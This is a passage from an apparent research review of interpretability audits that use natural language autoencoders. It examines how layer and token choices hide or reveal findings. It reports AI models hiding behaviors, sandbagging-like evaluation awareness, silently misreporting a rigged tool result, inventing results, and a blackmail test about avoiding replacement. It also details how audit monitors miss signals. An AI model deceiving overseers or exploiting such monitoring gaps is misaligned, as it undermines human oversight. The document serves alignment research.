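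The NLA had an advantage here, because its weights were copied from the organism and already contained some knowledge of the fictitious paper. The describer may therefore have supplied the Oxford study from that knowledge rather than from the activation. If the NLAs for the later layer started from the same copy, they would have had the same knowledge, so their failure to mention reward models is evidence against this explanation.

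### What the layer changed in the audit

In the full audit, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the organism and wrote a report on the cause of its behavior. A report counted as a success only if it showed that the organism knew its habits were documented reward-model biases. In a typical successful run, the agent got the organism to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA across the response, and found descriptions that linked the chocolate to known reward-model biases.

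Agents with the NLA could find the root cause without access to the organism's training data. NLAs also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. They did not help agents that could search only the pretraining documents, because these agents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

The NLA did not significantly increase the number of individual biases that agents found. Its main contribution was to connect them to a common cause, which the NLAs for the later layer failed to reveal. That layer is two thirds of the way through the model, the same depth as the main Claude NLAs, so an auditor who followed the usual practice would probably have missed the common cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list layer sensitivity among the limitations of NLAs.

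Anthropic has also described a simpler way to train a similar organism, using pairs of high- and low-scoring answers instead of reinforcement learning. Other researchers could use it to check whether the difference between layers recurs.

### Secret words that are easier to read in early layers

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained an NLA on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, two thirds of the way through the model. They then used it to decode states from other layers of models that Karvonen and colleagues had trained to keep a secret word. For six of the secret words, including "snow", "ship" and "moon", the NLA revealed the word more reliably from early-layer states than from layer 24.

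The NLA was not trained on early-layer states, so any mismatch should have made them harder to decode. Its success in decoding them is therefore good evidence that they represented the word in a more accessible form. Bazzani and Mossing present the six models as examples of this pattern, so the result does not show how common it is.

They also trained an NLA that receives the states from layers 8 to 35 together. It recovered the six words more often than the original NLA did, and performed about as well or better on most other tests. This only partly removes the need to choose one source layer, because the reconstructor still has to recover only the layer 24 state. Training therefore rewards the describer for mentioning information from other layers only when it helps reconstruct that state. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that some useful information may go unreported as a result.

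### Content at one token or throughout a passage

The choice of token can also change an auditor's conclusion. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers noticed that the model sometimes ignored tool results. In one test, the user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The system prompt said that the user could not see tool outputs and told the model to report results accurately. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy.

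The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then returned to that answer. References to deception and an incorrect report appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy at that point, not that it had planned to deceive the user. An auditor who decoded only the answer token might have suspected a plan, while one who decoded only the earlier tokens would have found no sign of deception.

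Attribution graphs, a separate method that estimates how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributes to an output, support the claim that the model had calculated the answer in advance. They showed features for numbers ending in 91 on the tokens of the original problem, and the model relied more on these features than on the tool's result. The graphs provide less support for the claim that the model had no plan to deceive. That claim depends mainly on the absence of references to such a plan at earlier tokens.

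Signs of dishonesty can be spread over several tokens. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and selected the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. NLA descriptions were about equally likely to mention the invention at any token of the invented passage, so averaging the states of neighboring tokens improved detection until the average included text outside the passage. In tests with secret words, the descriptions mentioned the word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than elsewhere, so averaging over more tokens steadily reduced the success rate.

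Some content persists for much longer. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues decoded five such transcripts, each involving a different language. Each transcript's descriptions repeatedly mentioned its language well before the model switched to it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian example, "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers later found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated responses. Even a small random sample of tokens would have had a good chance of revealing this problem.

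### Fifty random tokens and the blackmail test

Random samples of tokens are less reliable for detecting brief signals, such as signs that a model recognizes it is being tested (evaluation awareness). For Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if the description of any of 50 random response tokens indicated it.

By this measure, the model was aware of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never wrote that it suspected a test. The measure also changed as expected when the researchers altered the model or the prompts. Adding a vector associated with being tested raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the vector lowered it. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to seem more realistic never increased it.

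The exception was an evaluation that tests whether the model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript where it did not, the NLA's output included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model had written nothing of the kind. Across the whole evaluation, however, the NLA measure counted a smaller share of transcripts as aware than the share in which the model openly wrote about being in a test.

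Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this partly to sampling. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and the model's comments about a test took up only a small part of them. If a signal is present at a share p of the tokens, the chance that n random tokens all miss it is approximately

(1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows the results for a few values of p.

| Share of tokens with the signal | Chance that 50 random tokens all miss it | Tokens needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
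|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 299 |
| 1.3% | 52% | 229 |
| 5% | 8% | 59 |
| 30% | almost zero | 9 |

The same rule can make long responses seem less aware than short ones. Suppose a model considers, for exactly 20 tokens, whether it is being tested. In a response of 200 tokens, a sample of 50 would almost certainly include at least one of those 20. In a response of 5,000 tokens, a sample of 50 would miss all of them about 82% of the time. Differences in this measure between evaluations may therefore partly reflect response length.

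But sampling does not fully explain the result, because the researchers also decoded tokens next to the passages where the model openly wrote about a test, and those descriptions did not express awareness either. A larger random sample would therefore have helped less than the table suggests.

This is surprising, because a decoder that only reconstructed the recent text should have mentioned the test at the tokens just after such a passage. The state at the chosen layer may have represented something else more strongly, or the NLA may have left the information out. Either way, the result shows that an NLA can omit something the model has just written. It also weakens the case that the model had no plan to deceive in the tool example, since that conclusion relied on the absence of certain descriptions.

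### Real rates, and better ways to choose tokens

How useful 50 tokens are depends on how common the relevant descriptions are. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) measured how common they are by decoding every token of their transcripts, which produced 4.7 million descriptions. They used the four open models for which trained NLAs were available. A language model judged whether each description concerned the threat an auditor would be looking for.

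On three of the four datasets, between 1.3% and 30% of the descriptions revealed the threat. These datasets covered lies, secret words and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in the text a model processes. Decoding 50 random tokens would be more than enough at 30%, but at 1.3% it would miss the threat about half the time. The true miss rate could be higher, because these shares are averages and some transcripts may contain far fewer relevant tokens.

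On the fourth dataset, which also concerned attacks, 68 to 86% of the descriptions qualified. Qualifying was easier there because the prompts told the model to protect an access code, and a description of the model following this instruction could count even without an attack.

Torrielli and colleagues also tested ways to choose which tokens to decode. A simple classifier that used only a token's position and its role in the conversation, such as user message or reply, usually did better than measurements of the model's attention, predictions or hidden states. On three datasets, decoding the best 5% of tokens retained 95.8% of the success rate from decoding all of them. However, the researchers trained the classifier on labeled transcripts containing the same kind of threat. An auditor looking for an unknown problem would not have such labels.

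A smaller experiment suggests the best rule for selecting tokens depends on the test. *nla verbalizations on auditbench llama 70b*, an informal forum post, compared random tokens with tokens whose states the NLA reconstructed especially well or badly. Random tokens gave the best results on single-turn tests, while badly reconstructed tokens did best on a separate set of multi-turn tests. The experiment used only five runs per model, and the classifier that guessed the hidden behavior already had a list of the possible behaviors.

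### Layer choices in AuditBench

Larger audits do not always give better evidence about layers. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behavior. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only hold ordinary conversations with the model. The researchers then gave it one extra tool at a time.

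| Tool | Layer, of 80 | Tokens | Result compared with conversation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 40 | every token in 50 general prompts | better on 8 of 14 behaviors |
| Steering with vectors from confessions | 40 | added at every token | better on 8 of 14 behaviors |
| Steering towards honesty | 40 | added at every token | worse, at 22.3% overall |
| Logit lens | 50 | those where the readout differed enough from the final output | little benefit |
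| Sparse autoencoder | 50 | those with coherent features | little benefit |

The two best tools in the table and the worst one all used layer 40, so the differences between tools cannot show whether layer 40 or layer 50 was better. Both layers are within the workspace band that Gong and colleagues identified for this model.

The agent's success rate is also an indirect measure of what a tool decoded. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes used a tool too little, failed to separate useful results from noise, or failed to turn good evidence into the right guess. An oracle could therefore reveal a behavior at layer 40 without improving the agent's score. Some behaviors also appear only in particular contexts, and if general prompts don't trigger them, no layer or token would reveal them.

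### Three depths in a test of hidden evaluation awareness

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) compared layers using the same decoder in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to include the sign "§" in its answer when it recognized a test, but to avoid mentioning the test or the sign in its reasoning. The sign provides a label for each prompt, which the study of Opus 4.6 lacked. But it mostly reflects the format of test questions, not suspicion about the user's intentions.

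The researchers built their decoders on the original model, so the decoders had no information about the meaning of the sign. They used them to predict from earlier hidden states whether the sign would appear, and measured the results by ROC AUC, where 0.5 is chance. They chose the layers differently for each decoder:

| Decoder | Choice of layers | Best median AUC over four datasets |
|---|---|---|
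| Linear probes | one layer for each probe and position, chosen with separate data from the original model | 0.661 |
| J-lens | average over layers 24 to 58 of 64, based on the workspace band in Claude | 0.717 |
| Activation oracle | 25, 50 and 75% depth | 0.632, at 75% depth |

The oracle's best result came from 75% depth, but this is weak evidence that later layers are better. Donnelly and colleagues tried 18 combinations of depth, question wording and scoring, and chose the best one using the same four datasets on which they reported the result. To check how much the oracle's training contributed, they gave the original model the same states and questions. It scored 0.362 with the oracle's best combination and 0.580 with its own. Much of the oracle's apparent success could therefore come from choosing among many noisy results.

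Fixing the J-lens layers in advance avoids this problem for depth, although the researchers still tried 22 ways of scoring the readouts. But averaging over the whole band could hide evaluation awareness that is readable in only a few layers. The band also came from Claude, and Gong and colleagues found that it began much earlier in a similar Qwen model.

The choice of token had a more consistent effect. All three methods gave their best median results at the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason. On a dataset of real conversations, the best probe scored 0.794 there, 0.640 at the start of the reasoning and close to chance further into it. This matches the result for the reward-model organism, where the most informative token was the marker that opens the assistant's turn. One of the four datasets was misleading, because the first word of each prompt predicted the sign almost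 perfectly. On another, none of the three methods did clearly better than chance, even at the end of the prompt.

### How often a choice hides a finding

The reward-model organism shows that a reasonable choice of layer can hide the main finding of an audit, and the tool example shows that a reasonable choice of token can too. Neither example shows how often this happens. Researchers noticed the problem in the organism because earlier work had located the concept at another layer. If an auditor picks an uninformative layer in a model whose problem is unknown, the result looks the same as if the model had no problem.

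For tokens, the rates that Torrielli and colleagues measured provide a first estimate, but only for particular threats and one layer in each model. For layers, researchers could train the same decoder at several depths, apply it to all 56 AuditBench models, and count how many behaviors it reveals at only some depths. This requires models with known behaviors, because researchers otherwise can't distinguish a missed finding from a true absence.
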